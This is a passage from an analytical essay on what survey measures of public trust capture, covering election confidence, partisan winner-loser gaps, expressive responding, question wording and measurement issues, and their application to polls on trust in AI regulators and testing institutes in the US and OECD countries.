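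The most detailed evidence that election administration affects confidence comes from *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter, 2026). Ritter used an index, modelled on the EPI, that scores more than 3,000 counties from 0 to 100 on 19 components, and matched the scores to the answers of over 50,000 registered voters in surveys from 2012 to 2022. His multilevel models give each county and year its own baseline, so that a year in which everyone was more confident is not mistaken for an effect of better administration. They also adjust for party, education, income, race and state voting laws.

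Going from the worst possible score to the best raised the chance that a person was very confident in the count of their own vote from 67.0% to 71.7%. For the county, state and national counts, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The averages don't show the difference between winners and losers. Winners are people whose party won the presidential or Senate race in their state. The table shows the predicted share of each group who were very confident, at the two ends of the index.

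| Count and type of race | Worst administration: winners / losers | Best administration: winners / losers |
|---|---|---|
| Own vote, presidential | 73% / 61% | 70% / 73% |
| Own vote, Senate | 75% / 63% | 73% / 71% |
| County, Senate | 68% / 52% | about 60% / 60% |
| State, presidential | 56% / 43% | about 47% / 47% |
| State, Senate | 64% / 43% | about 50% / 45% |
| National, Senate | 40% / 22% | about 28% / 28% |

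In all six rows, the gap shrinks until it is no longer statistically significant. Ritter found no such narrowing of the gap between presidential winners and losers for the county and national counts.

Much of the narrowing comes from winners becoming less confident. In the fifth row, winners' confidence falls by 14 points while losers' rises by only 2. If the two groups are the same size, average confidence in the state count is about 6 points lower where administration is best. If people were simply recognising good work, one would expect it to be higher there.

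Ritter suggests that winners prefer the rules they won under and dislike changes that help the other side vote, but leaves this for later research to test. The index may also partly reflect regional politics. Scores tend to be lower in the Deep South, so the worst and best counties tend to differ in many other ways too. Ritter adjusted for several of these differences, but the study is observational and there may be others he did not measure.

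He also uses an unusual definition of a presidential winner, under which a Democrat in California counts as a winner even when a Republican wins the presidency. He chose it because using the national winner gave results that contradicted earlier research. Even so, his presidential winners were about 8 points less confident in the national count than his losers. His figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the winner effect.

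The 22-point effect that Sances and Stewart found for people's own vote is better for this purpose. The whole range of Ritter's index is worth less than 5 points on a similar question, and few counties are near either end of it. In 2022 the standard deviation of the scores was 14.7, so a county that was better run by one standard deviation would gain roughly

4.6 × 14.7 / 100 ≈ 0.7 points

State-level evidence is mixed. *Partisanship and the Gender Gap in Perceptions of Election Integrity* (DeRagon and Tolbert, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that administration generally matters less to confidence than a voter's party and whether their side won. Bowler and colleagues (2015) found that people in states with better administration were more likely to think US elections were fair. But for the 2020 election, Bowler and Donovan found little relationship between a state's EPI score and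 confidence in the count.

*State Confidence in Elections*, by Loffredo and Stewart, compares three explanations for differences in state confidence between 2012 and 2024: election results, practices and legislation. When Democrats won, confidence was higher among Democrats and much lower among Republicans. Republicans were also less confident where more people voted by mail and where counting took longer, but Democrats were not. New election laws, whether they expanded or restricted access to voting, did not raise confidence among Democrats or Republicans and probably lowered it. The paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so its results can't show how much larger the effect of winning is.

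Republicans' reactions to heavy mail voting and slow counting suggest that people notice how their state runs elections. But neither practice is a fault in itself, and a slow count may be a careful one, so these reactions don't show that people are judging the quality of the procedures.

Communication seems to affect confidence too. Suttmann-Lea and Merivaki (2022), in *The Impact of Voter Education on Voter Confidence*, found that in 2020 voters were more confident in states where officials devoted more resources to voter education. They argue that education improves people's experience of voting and makes elections more transparent. It might also reassure people, which would raise confidence without making the count more accurate. Because their study is observational, it cannot easily separate these explanations.

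### When one party writes the rules

In March 2021, after losing the presidential race and two Senate seats, Georgia's Republicans passed an election law known as SB 202. Every Republican legislator who voted supported it and every Democrat opposed it. The word "confidence" appears in it nine times, and one of its stated aims was to restore confidence "on all sides of the political spectrum".

The changes increased reported confidence mostly among Republicans. Hood and McKee report that in spring 2021, 78% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats said the changes had made them more confident in the state's election system. After the 2022 midterms, 59% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said so.

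Hood and McKee then tested whether people who liked the law were more confident in the 2022 count. Republicans who said the law had greatly increased their confidence had an 84% chance of being very confident in the count of their own vote, compared with 17% for those who said it had greatly decreased their confidence. Among Democrats, opinion of the law made no difference to confidence in that count.

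These numbers probably overstate the law's effect on Republicans' confidence. Fewer than 4% of them said it had greatly decreased their confidence, so the 17% estimate is based on very few people. The study is also observational, and people who already trusted Georgia's elections may have been more inclined to praise the law. The timing suggests that the election result was the main cause of the rise in confidence. Republican confidence in the statewide count barely changed when the law passed, and it rose by 42 points after the party won, even though fewer Republicans by then credited the law.

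Hood and McKee agree that winning was the main reason for the recovery. They doubt that the law's contents did much to reassure anyone, and think Republicans mostly responded to knowing that their own party had changed the rules. If so, the law worked largely as a cue from Republican leaders. Democrats heard the opposite from their own leaders, who called it voter suppression.

Georgia is part of a national trend. Suppose a state gets a point for each of six policies that make voting easier, such as same-day registration and early voting, and loses one or two points for requiring voters to show identification. In 1996 these scores had almost no correlation with how Democratic or Republican a state was, but by 2024 the correlation was 0.69. Voters' opinions fit this pattern. In 2008, Republicans in Republican-leaning states agreed with their state's procedures 2 points more than Republicans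 in Democratic-leaning states did. By 2024 the difference was 31 points.

People who agree with their state's election rules tend to be more confident in its vote count. Among Republicans, those who agree with their state on four much-debated policies are 15 points more likely to trust the count than those who disagree on all four. The difference is 21 points for people with no party and 5 for Democrats. For Republicans, the effect of their side winning the state is about twice as large as the effect of agreeing with its rules, at 32 points. For Democrats, the two effects are about the same, with winning at 6 points. These estimates come from states that changed their rules over time, so they are stronger evidence than a simple comparison between states, but they are still observational.

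An experiment with 15,000 people before the 2024 election provides evidence that election rules affect confidence. Respondents rated their confidence in imaginary elections with randomly chosen rules, and those who disliked a rule were generally less confident when an election used it. Requiring photo identification raised confidence among supporters of both parties, and it did so more than telling them that their own party ran the state. The effect in real elections is probably smaller, because the descriptions left out almost everything except the rules.

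This is the best evidence that procedures can affect confidence independently of who wins. But respondents had no information about how accurately officials counted in these imaginary elections, so they could agree with a rule without knowing whether it works. A state could raise confidence by adopting a popular rule even if the rule made no difference to accuracy.

### How the effects compare

The evidence suggests that process affects people's confidence in elections, but usually less than winning does, and that people's responses to process often depend on their party. Disagreements over procedures affect confidence more than differences in county administration do, but they concern which rules people like rather than how well officials apply them.

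In the equation T = aQ + bZ, a appears to be above zero for American elections but small compared with b. These studies may underestimate a for two reasons. First, the available indexes measure convenience better than accuracy, and measuring quality poorly tends to make its effect look smaller than it is. Second, American elections are mostly accurate, so differences in counting quality may be too small for voters to notice. Neither reason applies to Georgia's hand count, where officials published strong evidence about the count itself and most Republicans still rejected the result.

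A serious failure might affect confidence much more, but there are few recent examples to study. The obvious one is the 2000 election in Florida. Hood and McKee note that its problems damaged trust in the political system, especially among voters on the losing side.

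## What a survey answer about trust records

When a pollster asks whether someone trusts an election office, the answer depends partly on how well the office seems to work. It also depends on which side is in power and on what politicians say about the office. One way to write this is

T = a + bQ + cP + dE + e

T is one person's answer, equal to 1 if they trust the institution and 0 if they don't. The trust metric is the average of T over the sample. The simpler equation T = aQ + bZ used Z for everything except quality. Here P, E and e replace Z, and the weight on quality is b instead of a.

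### The terms of the equation

The constant a is the trust that remains when every other term is zero. It includes how readily a person trusts institutions in general.

Q is the institution's quality as far as the respondent can see it. Voters can see some things for themselves. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab reports that they tend to be less confident if they had problems at the polling place, and more confident if they waited only a short time and the staff seemed competent. But they don't see the counting. If Q* is the real quality of the work, then roughly

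Q = vQ* + m

where v is how much of the real quality shows and m is impressions from elsewhere, such as advertising. An improvement in the work therefore raises trust by b × v for each unit of Q*. If v is close to zero, trust hardly responds, however much people care about quality.

P is 1 if the respondent's side is in power and 0 if not, so c is the difference in trust between the two groups, all else equal. E, for elite cues, is positive when politicians the respondent follows praise the institution and negative when they attack it. In *Trump and Trust*, a survey experiment, people who had read claims of election fraud expressed significantly more negative attitudes to elections and democracy, even when the claims came without evidence. P and E tend to change together, as they did in 2024, so c and d are hard to estimate separately.

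The last term, e, is noise from sources such as a misread question or a passing mood. It averages out in a large sample if it is random.

Constant errors don't affect comparisons of one institution over time, because subtracting one survey from the next cancels them. T is then a good proxy for Q* if b and v are both large and the party and cue terms are small or stay the same. Comparing two countries is harder because the value of a may differ between them.

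The equation is a simplification. For example, Ritter's study of American counties suggests that b is larger for losers than for winners. The equation also leaves out other influences, such as how close the race was. In 2020, voters were less confident in their own state's count where the presidential race was closer, whichever candidate won the state. The MIT lab thinks this is because candidates in close races accuse each other of dirty tricks.

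### How a gain can disappear

Suppose that 60% of the governing party's supporters trust an AI regulator, and 34% of everyone else does, a gap of 26 points. If the party has the support of 45% of the electorate, total trust is

0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 34 ≈ 45.7%

The party then becomes unpopular for unrelated reasons, and its support falls by 12 points, to 33%. If the people who leave become as distrustful as other non-supporters, total trust falls by 0.12 × 26 ≈ 3.1 points:

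0.33 × 60 + 0.67 × 34 ≈ 42.6%

Now suppose that over the same period the regulator also improves its work, and that this raises trust by 3 points in both groups:

0.33 × 63 + 0.67 × 37 ≈ 45.6%

The published figure has moved by a tenth of a point, so it doesn't show the improvement. Without the improvement, the figure would have fallen three points for reasons unrelated to the regulator, and a minister would have had to explain the fall.

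Publishing the figures by party doesn't solve the problem. Trust rises by 3 points in each group, but the same pattern can appear when nobody's trust has changed. Suppose half of the people who left the party trusted the regulator, and none of them changed their minds about it. They were less trusting than the average supporter and more trusting than the average non-supporter, so their move raises trust to 63.6% among supporters and 36.9% among non-supporters, while total trust stays at 45.7%. Researchers would need a panel survey, which follows the same people over time, to distinguish this case from a real improvement.

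Sampling error alone can also make two polls of 1,000 people each differ by about 4 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 people in each poll.

### Expressive responding

Part of the gap between parties may exist only in surveys. In 1988, after eight years of a Republican president, US unemployment was 5.5%, down from 7.1% in 1980. In a national survey that year, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of those Democrats may have known that unemployment had fallen but not wanted to give Republicans credit.

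Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this by paying people to be accurate. In 2004 and 2008 they asked national samples of Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered a random group $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured partisan bias as the share of answers that were wrong in favor of the respondent's party, minus the share wrong in the other direction. Payment cut this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

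In the 2008 survey, a third group got no money, only an on-screen appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points with neither payment nor the appeal, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal, so the appeal worked about as well as payment. Both effects were roughly half as large when the questions mentioned President Bush, though this difference could be due to chance.

Neither method made any difference among people who knew little about politics. This suggests that some well-informed people gave answers they could have corrected. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also found that small payments sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but they paid for "don't know" answers as well as correct ones. They found that people often recognise that they don't know an answer, so some of the gap probably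 comes from these people guessing in their party's favour.

If half of the 26-point gap in the example were insincere, a 12-point fall in the party's support would cut sincere trust by only about 1.6 points. But researchers can't test for insincerity by paying people for correct answers, because "do you trust this institution?" has no correct answer. And if they pay for answers on a disputed subject, people may say what they think the researchers believe.

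*Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) used bets to test whether people sincerely believed that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of fraud. Some of Donald Trump's supporters were predicting that proof of fraud would return him to power by a particular date, so the researchers let people bet on it. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would still be president after inauguration day. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 prize draw that would pay out only if they were right, 20.9% bet on Trump. About a fifth of the original predictions therefore seem to have been insincere.

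In July 2021 the rumour was that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted this with no money involved, and 14.5% of a separate random group bet on it for a chance at $500. The difference is well within sampling error.

Graham and Yair also used a list experiment, which lets people admit to a belief without anyone knowing that they hold it. Some respondents saw four statements about the election, such as "I voted in the election", and said only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus the claim that Biden won only through fraud. The difference between the two averages estimates how many people believe the claim. From the published counts for respondents of all parties,

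1.455 − 1.173 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. Among Republicans the estimate was 52.7%, compared with 55.0% when the researchers asked directly. Appeals for honesty made no detectable difference either, nor did giving people another question in which to say that electing Biden was the wrong decision.

The bets are an imperfect test of belief, because someone might sincerely believe the fraud happened but doubt that this would put Trump back in office. The respondents also came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they weren't a random sample of the public. Still, the methods gave consistent results. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third appeal for honesty and reaches the same conclusion.

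*Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern University's CCPP, describes an eight-wave panel study that also found little sign of people answering to show loyalty. The researchers invented falsehoods about each side during and after the 2020 campaign. If respondents were answering out of loyalty, they should have claimed to believe falsehoods about their opponents far more often than matching ones about their own side, but they tended to treat the two kinds alike.

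Sincere belief can still be weak. In Graham and Yair's survey, Republicans who attributed Biden's win to fraud were about evenly split between "definitely" and "probably". When people answered again in a later survey, those who had first said "definitely" averaged 0.91 and those who had said "probably" averaged 0.63, on a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (definitely fraud). A yes-or-no question would not distinguish a firm conviction from a hunch.

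Malka and Adelman's review, *Expressive Survey Responding*, finds only limited and ambiguous evidence that people answer divisive political questions insincerely. It also argues that when people's factual answers change in an experiment, it is often because those answers were interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that stays the same. If so, someone who distrusts election officials might concede that they counted the votes accurately and find another reason to distrust them.

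The winner-loser gap in election confidence therefore probably reflects mostly sincere beliefs. This makes the surveys better evidence of what people think, but not of how well officials count votes.

### What the question asks about

Small changes in a survey question can shift reported trust as much as a change of government does. Shortly before the 2020 election, the MIT Election Data and Science Lab asked Americans how confident they were that officials would count votes as voters intended. The share who were very confident depended on whose votes the question was about.

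| Votes the question asked about | Very confident |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own | 38% |
| The county or community | 35% |
| The state | 29% |
| The whole country | 15% |

The same people gave answers in the same week that would support a headline about either high or very low confidence. The lab warns that this makes it easy to pick whichever figure suits an argument.

Vaguer questions about trust tend to get more negative answers. In a Gallup poll just before the 2016 US election, 69% of respondents said they were very or somewhat confident that votes would be counted accurately across the country, but only 30% said they were confident in the "honesty of elections". Respondents could have taken the second question to include campaign money, the press or the candidates, none of which election officials control.

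Pollsters can fix much of this by naming the task, for example by asking whether people trust an AI testing institute to publish results that embarrass a large company. Keeping the same wording each year also stops a change in the question from looking like a change in trust.

People may not know enough to answer even a precise question. Voters know more about their own vote than about the rest of the country's because they filled in the ballot and watched it go into the box or the machine, but they did not see anyone count it. Their greater confidence in the count of their own vote may come partly from familiarity rather than evidence.

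### Opinions about bodies people have never heard of

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to a University of Cincinnati news item titled *Vanity Fair* (2019). Later experiments, reported in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986), suggested that people do this largely because the wording of the question and the way interviewers handle "don't know" pressure them to answer. In the early studies, when interviewers first offered people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share who gave an opinion fell from about a third to about one in ten.

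Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the test in Britain with two invented bills. About 15% of respondents supported or opposed a "Monetary Control Bill", and 11% supported or opposed an "Agricultural Trade Bill". These figures are lower than the American ones, probably because respondents could also choose "neither support nor oppose", and between a fifth and a quarter did. Counting those neutral answers as moderate views would mistake a lack of knowledge for an opinion.

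The answers followed patterns. Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the trade bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to. In an earlier American study, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real but very obscure bills, and Sturgis and Smith note that the answers were correlated with confidence in the government.

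This is a serious problem for polls about AI oversight institutions, most of which are new and little known. Suppose 10% of the public has heard of a testing institute, and all of them give an opinion of it. If a third of the remaining 90% also give one, three quarters of the opinions (30 of 40 percentage points) come from people who have never heard of the institute. Even if a no-opinion option cuts that third to a tenth, nearly half of the opinions (9 of 19 points) still come from them.

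Q is missing from the equation for these people. Their answers have to come from a, P, E and e, so a rise in trust may mean only that the government has become more popular. Pollsters should first ask whether respondents have heard of the body and what they think it does, then publish separate figures for those who know it. They should also report what share of the public this group makes up, because a trust figure of 70% means little if it describes 5% of the public.

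### Whether a question means the same to everyone

Comparing groups raises a further problem even when everyone has heard of the institution and answers sincerely. One person may call a decent regulator "fairly trustworthy" while another with the same opinion of it says "very trustworthy". Measurement invariance means that a question works the same way across groups, so that people with the same attitude tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. If A is a person's actual attitude, their answer is roughly

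answer = k + hA + noise

where k is how generously people in their group use the scale and h is how strongly their answers respond to a change in attitude. Invariance requires that k and h are the same in every group. If only h is the same, researchers can compare how much the groups' attitudes changed, but not their levels. This is one advantage of comparing election confidence before and after a result, because k cancels out.

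Researchers usually check for invariance by asking several questions about the same attitude and seeing whether the answers relate to each other the same way in each group. Many polls ask only one question about the attitude, so they don't allow this check.

Anchoring vignettes can correct for differences in how people use the scale. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary institutions as well as the real one. Suppose they describe a weak, a middling and a strong inspector, and two people each give the real regulator 3 out of 5.

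| | Weak | Middling | Strong | Real regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Anna and Ben give the regulator the same score, but Anna thinks it is better than the middling inspector and Ben thinks it is worse. Their disagreement shows up when their scores are compared with how each of them rated the vignettes.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. Correcting the answers with vignettes reversed the countries' ranking.

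The vignette method assumes that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way and applies the same standard to the imaginary bodies as to the real one. The second assumption is doubtful when partisanship affects answers. Someone who gives a real regulator a low rating out of party loyalty has no reason to do the same to an imaginary one, so vignettes would not remove expressive responding and may even make it look like a real difference of opinion.

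### Errors that better surveys cannot fix

A survey would avoid all these problems if it named a task, let people say they didn't know, interviewed the same people each time and got sincere answers on a common scale. The noise would shrink, and so would the insincere part of the gap between parties. But people would still sincerely trust an institution more when their own side ran it, and they would still know only about the work they could see.

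More attentive respondents would not necessarily help. Prior and colleagues found that when respondents were neither paid for accuracy nor asked for it, those who knew more about politics showed more partisan bias in their answers about the economy. Bullock and Lenz (2019) point out in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that political scientists widely believe people construct many survey answers on the spot rather than report settled beliefs. People are especially likely to do this when asked about a little-known AI evaluator.

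The OECD's Trust Survey covered 33 member countries in 2025. The OECD describes the results as perceptions "based on different levels of knowledge" and says they complement performance indicators. Governments can learn from them that people misunderstand an institution or feel badly treated by it, which performance records may miss.

An inspector's visible results can even make a weaker inspector look better. Suppose two institutes each test a model with ten dangerous faults. One finds and publishes nine of them, while the other finds and publishes three. The public doesn't hear about the seven faults that the weaker institute missed. People who take a short list of faults as a sign that things are under control would trust that institute more. In that case v is negative, and even a perfectly conducted survey would rank the two institutes in the wrong order.

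## Party and trust in the bodies that regulate AI

The Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI regulation both before and after the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025. For AI oversight, these two surveys are the closest equivalent to polls taken before and after an election.

### Before and after the change of president

In August 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the share with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

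| Little or no confidence in | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| The government: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| The government: all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Companies: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Companies: all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |

Under Joe Biden, Democrats were 16 points less sceptical of the government than Republicans were. Under Donald Trump, Republicans were 13 points less sceptical than Democrats. The difference-in-differences formula for elections gives

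effect of the change of president = 20 − (−9) = 29 points

This is within the range of the election effects, which ran from about 20 points to about 50 in most of the surveys. The comparison is loose because Pew's surveys were 18 months apart rather than a few weeks. Events in AI over that time may have affected one party more than the other. Some people may also have switched party without changing their minds about regulation.

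The total barely registers the shift. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, describe the rise from 62% to 67% as slight. In their data Republicans and Republican leaners are 46% of adults, and Democrats and Democratic leaners are 49%, so the expected change in the total is

0.46 × (−9) + 0.49 × 20 ≈ 5.7 points

Republicans took about 4 points off the total and Democrats added about 10.

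Having their own side in power made Republicans less sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI, but it didn't make most of them confident, as it did with elections. After Trump's 2024 victory, 88% of Republicans were confident in the national vote count. With Trump in charge of AI policy, 61% still had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI.

The shift in opinion on companies is harder to explain, because no election replaced the management of OpenAI or Google. Republicans and Democrats had almost identical opinions of AI companies in 2024, but were 12 points apart by 2026. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in a survey of corporate reputations, where OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Part of the shift on government may therefore come from a wider change in how each party feels about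 AI. The same formula gives a shift of 13 points on companies, and subtracting this from the shift on government leaves about 16 points specific to the government.

That subtraction is rough because AI companies were not politically neutral over this period. For example, the heads of Google and Meta attended Trump's inauguration. But the company figures still suggest that an independent evaluator can't count on escaping party politics just because it is outside government.

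Pew also ran a survey in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

The EU result may reflect attitudes toward international rules rather than the quality of European regulators. In a Fox News (2026) poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Someone who dislikes international rules has a reason to distrust the EU on AI without knowing anything about its AI Office.

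The March 2025 figures are not directly comparable with the others. That month, 44% of all adults had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, while the shares with at least some confidence were 29% in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026. The gap is more likely due to differences in Pew's question wording than to trust rising by 15 points and then falling by 19.

### Supporters of governing parties in other countries

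The OECD's 2025 survey asked people whether the party they had voted for, or would have voted for, was now in government, and how much they trusted several institutions on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 6 or more counted as trust. *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 54% of governing-party supporters trusted the national government, compared with 28% of other people. The gap ranged from 7 points in Lithuania to 39 in Italy. The table shows the average gap for each institution.

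| Institution | Gap between supporters and others |
|---|---|
| National government | 26 points |
| National legislature | 19 |
| Regional government | 18 |
| National civil service | 15 |
| Political parties | 15 |
| Local government | 14 |
| Police | 12 |
| Regional civil service | 12 |

An AI testing institute is probably most like the civil service, since its staff work under ministers but usually stay when the government changes. In the 17 countries with data from all three rounds of the survey, the gap in trust in the civil service between governing-party supporters and everyone else grew from 10 points in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 15 in 2025. Trust among governing-party supporters stayed at roughly 57%, while trust among everyone else fell from 47% to 43% and then 42%.

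If the civil service had become worse, trust should have fallen among both government and opposition voters. But governments may also have put more pressure on their officials, and opposition voters would be the first to object. The OECD says only that large gaps in trust may mean political attitudes are spreading to institutions that are supposed to be neutral.

These gaps are weaker evidence of a party effect than Pew's reversal is. They compare different people at one moment, and people who trust institutions in general may be more likely to vote for parties that end up governing. Supporters are also more likely to feel that they have a say in what the government does (38%, against 25% of others), and this feeling goes with even larger differences in trust than party does. Among people who feel they have a say, 69% trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who don't. If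 having a say causes all of that 47-point difference, it would explain about 6 of the 26 points:

(0.38 − 0.25) × 47 ≈ 6

Differences linked to money and education are smaller. People with financial worries are 18 points less likely to trust the national government than people without them, and trust differs by 14 points between people with high and low levels of education.

The same survey asked about AI, though mostly about government agencies using it rather than regulating it. Respondents judged whether agencies would meet six expectations. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that AI would make services better suited to people's needs and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer expected agencies to treat people fairly (35%), be open about their use of AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%). About a third (35%) were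 not confident about any of the six.

Up to a quarter of the answers to these questions were "don't know" (about one in ten) or the midpoint of the scale. The OECD takes this as a sign that many people lack the information to judge, and warns against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes.

Its comparison between countries supports that warning. Within countries, people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI. But people in high-trust countries are not consistently more optimistic than people in low-trust ones. In Norway, for example, over 40% of people thought agencies would meet none of the six expectations. If people were judging how carefully their government handles technology, optimism would probably be higher in well-governed countries. The answers seem to reflect people's general outlook more than their government's record.

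One question closer to AI oversight asked whether the government would appropriately regulate new technologies, such as AI, if they became available. Across the OECD, 42% thought this likely, with country figures ranging from 26% in Latvia to 60% in Switzerland. The average has been stable since 2023.

### Whom Americans wanted to regulate AI in autumn 2026

Low confidence in the government has not made Americans want less regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies'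 leaders.

Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Entity | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

This result may overstate public trust in independent evaluators, because respondents were choosing between descriptions rather than actual organisations. "Independent experts" sounds trustworthy by definition, and a new agency has no record of mistakes. A real evaluator that accepts invitations from AI companies might score below 48% if the question named it and described how it works.

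Neither party had a clear lead on AI in a September poll of 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Earlier that month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage. Rasmussen polled voters rather than all adults, which may explain part of the difference.

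Some Republicans also criticised their own party's administration. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. A third of Republicans agreed, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

### Whether the shift is a reasonable response to policy

Presidents decide much of what the federal government does about AI, and a new president can change a regulator's rules, leadership and budget within weeks. People who then change their opinion of the regulator may be responding to those changes. Presidents don't count votes, and the quality of vote counting (Q in the survey equation) stays almost the same around an election while party (P) changes. With AI regulation, Q and P changed together.

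In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to remove rules that slowed the industry, although it also called for testing models for national-security risks. The Washington Times (2026) links the parties' changing opinions of AI companies to this turn towards deregulation. 商傳媒 reports that Congress had still not passed an AI regulation bill by October 2026. Several leading developers had promised Trump that they would follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no penalty for breaches.

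The federal testing institute changed less. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center dropped some of its broader safety work to concentrate on national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on supporting American industry. But it continued to test models, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less secure than American ones.

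So a well-informed person who wanted broad oversight of AI had good reason to lose confidence in the government, but much less reason to doubt the institute's ability to test a model for hacking skills. Pew asked only about "the U.S. government", so its results can't show whether people made this distinction.

Regulation became looser and the other party took power, and either change could explain the direction of the 20-point shift in Democrats' answers. Their answers therefore do not help to separate the effect of policy from that of party.

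Republicans' answers are more informative. In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) began on 17 February 2026, the same day as Pew's, most Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, as did most Democrats and independents. If people who want more regulation respond to policy, looser regulation should have made them less confident, whichever party they support. Yet the share of Republicans who lacked confidence fell by 9 points. The Next Web (2026) suggests that the public had noticed the failure to produce a coherent federal framework, but this could explain only the Democrats' answers.

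Perhaps the Republicans who wanted less regulation were pleased enough to outweigh the rest. In Navigator's October poll, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, which leaves 39% who did not. If confidence among the 61% stayed the same, the others must have gained

9 / 0.39 ≈ 23 points

If confidence fell by 5 points among the 61% who wanted more regulation, it must have risen by about 31 points among the others. A rise that large is possible, and the share wanting more regulation was probably a little lower in February. But it seems more likely that many Republicans who wanted stricter rules became more confident because Trump was now in charge.

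Democrats and Republicans may also mean different things by effective regulation. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. They disagree more about reducing environmental harm and competing with other countries. A Republican who cares most about staying ahead of China could reasonably think regulation became more effective in 2025 while still wanting stricter rules on some other risk.

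### How to separate updating from loyalty

Reasoned updating and party loyalty predict different patterns, which better surveys could look for.

| What to check | If people respond to policy | If people respond to party | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change | People who want the same policy move the same way, whatever their party | The parties move in opposite directions | Opposite directions from 2024 to 2026, though the parties' aims partly differ |
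| Timing | Confidence changes when policy changes | Confidence changes when the president changes | The parties were 18 points apart by March 2025 |
| Who changes | Mostly people who know what changed | People who know nothing about it too | These polls did not measure it |
| What else changes | Only opinions of the bodies affected | Opinions of unaffected bodies too | Opinions of AI companies also split by party |
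| New policy, same president | Both parties judge its content | The president's party approves whatever it is | Most Republicans backed testing when Trump was considering it |

The timing slightly supports party loyalty as the explanation. The March 2025 survey came before the Commerce Department renamed the institute and before the AI Action Plan. If these decisions had mattered much to people, the gap between the parties should have grown, but it was 13 points in February 2026. However, the surveys used different questions, and the Biden order was already gone by March 2025, so people may have changed their views before the first survey.

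To identify the people who are responding to policy, a survey would have to test what they know about the policy itself, for example whether companies must report their test results to the government. A general political quiz would not identify them, because people who follow politics closely often show more party bias. The survey should also follow the same people over time, to see whether those who learn about a change are the ones who change their minds.

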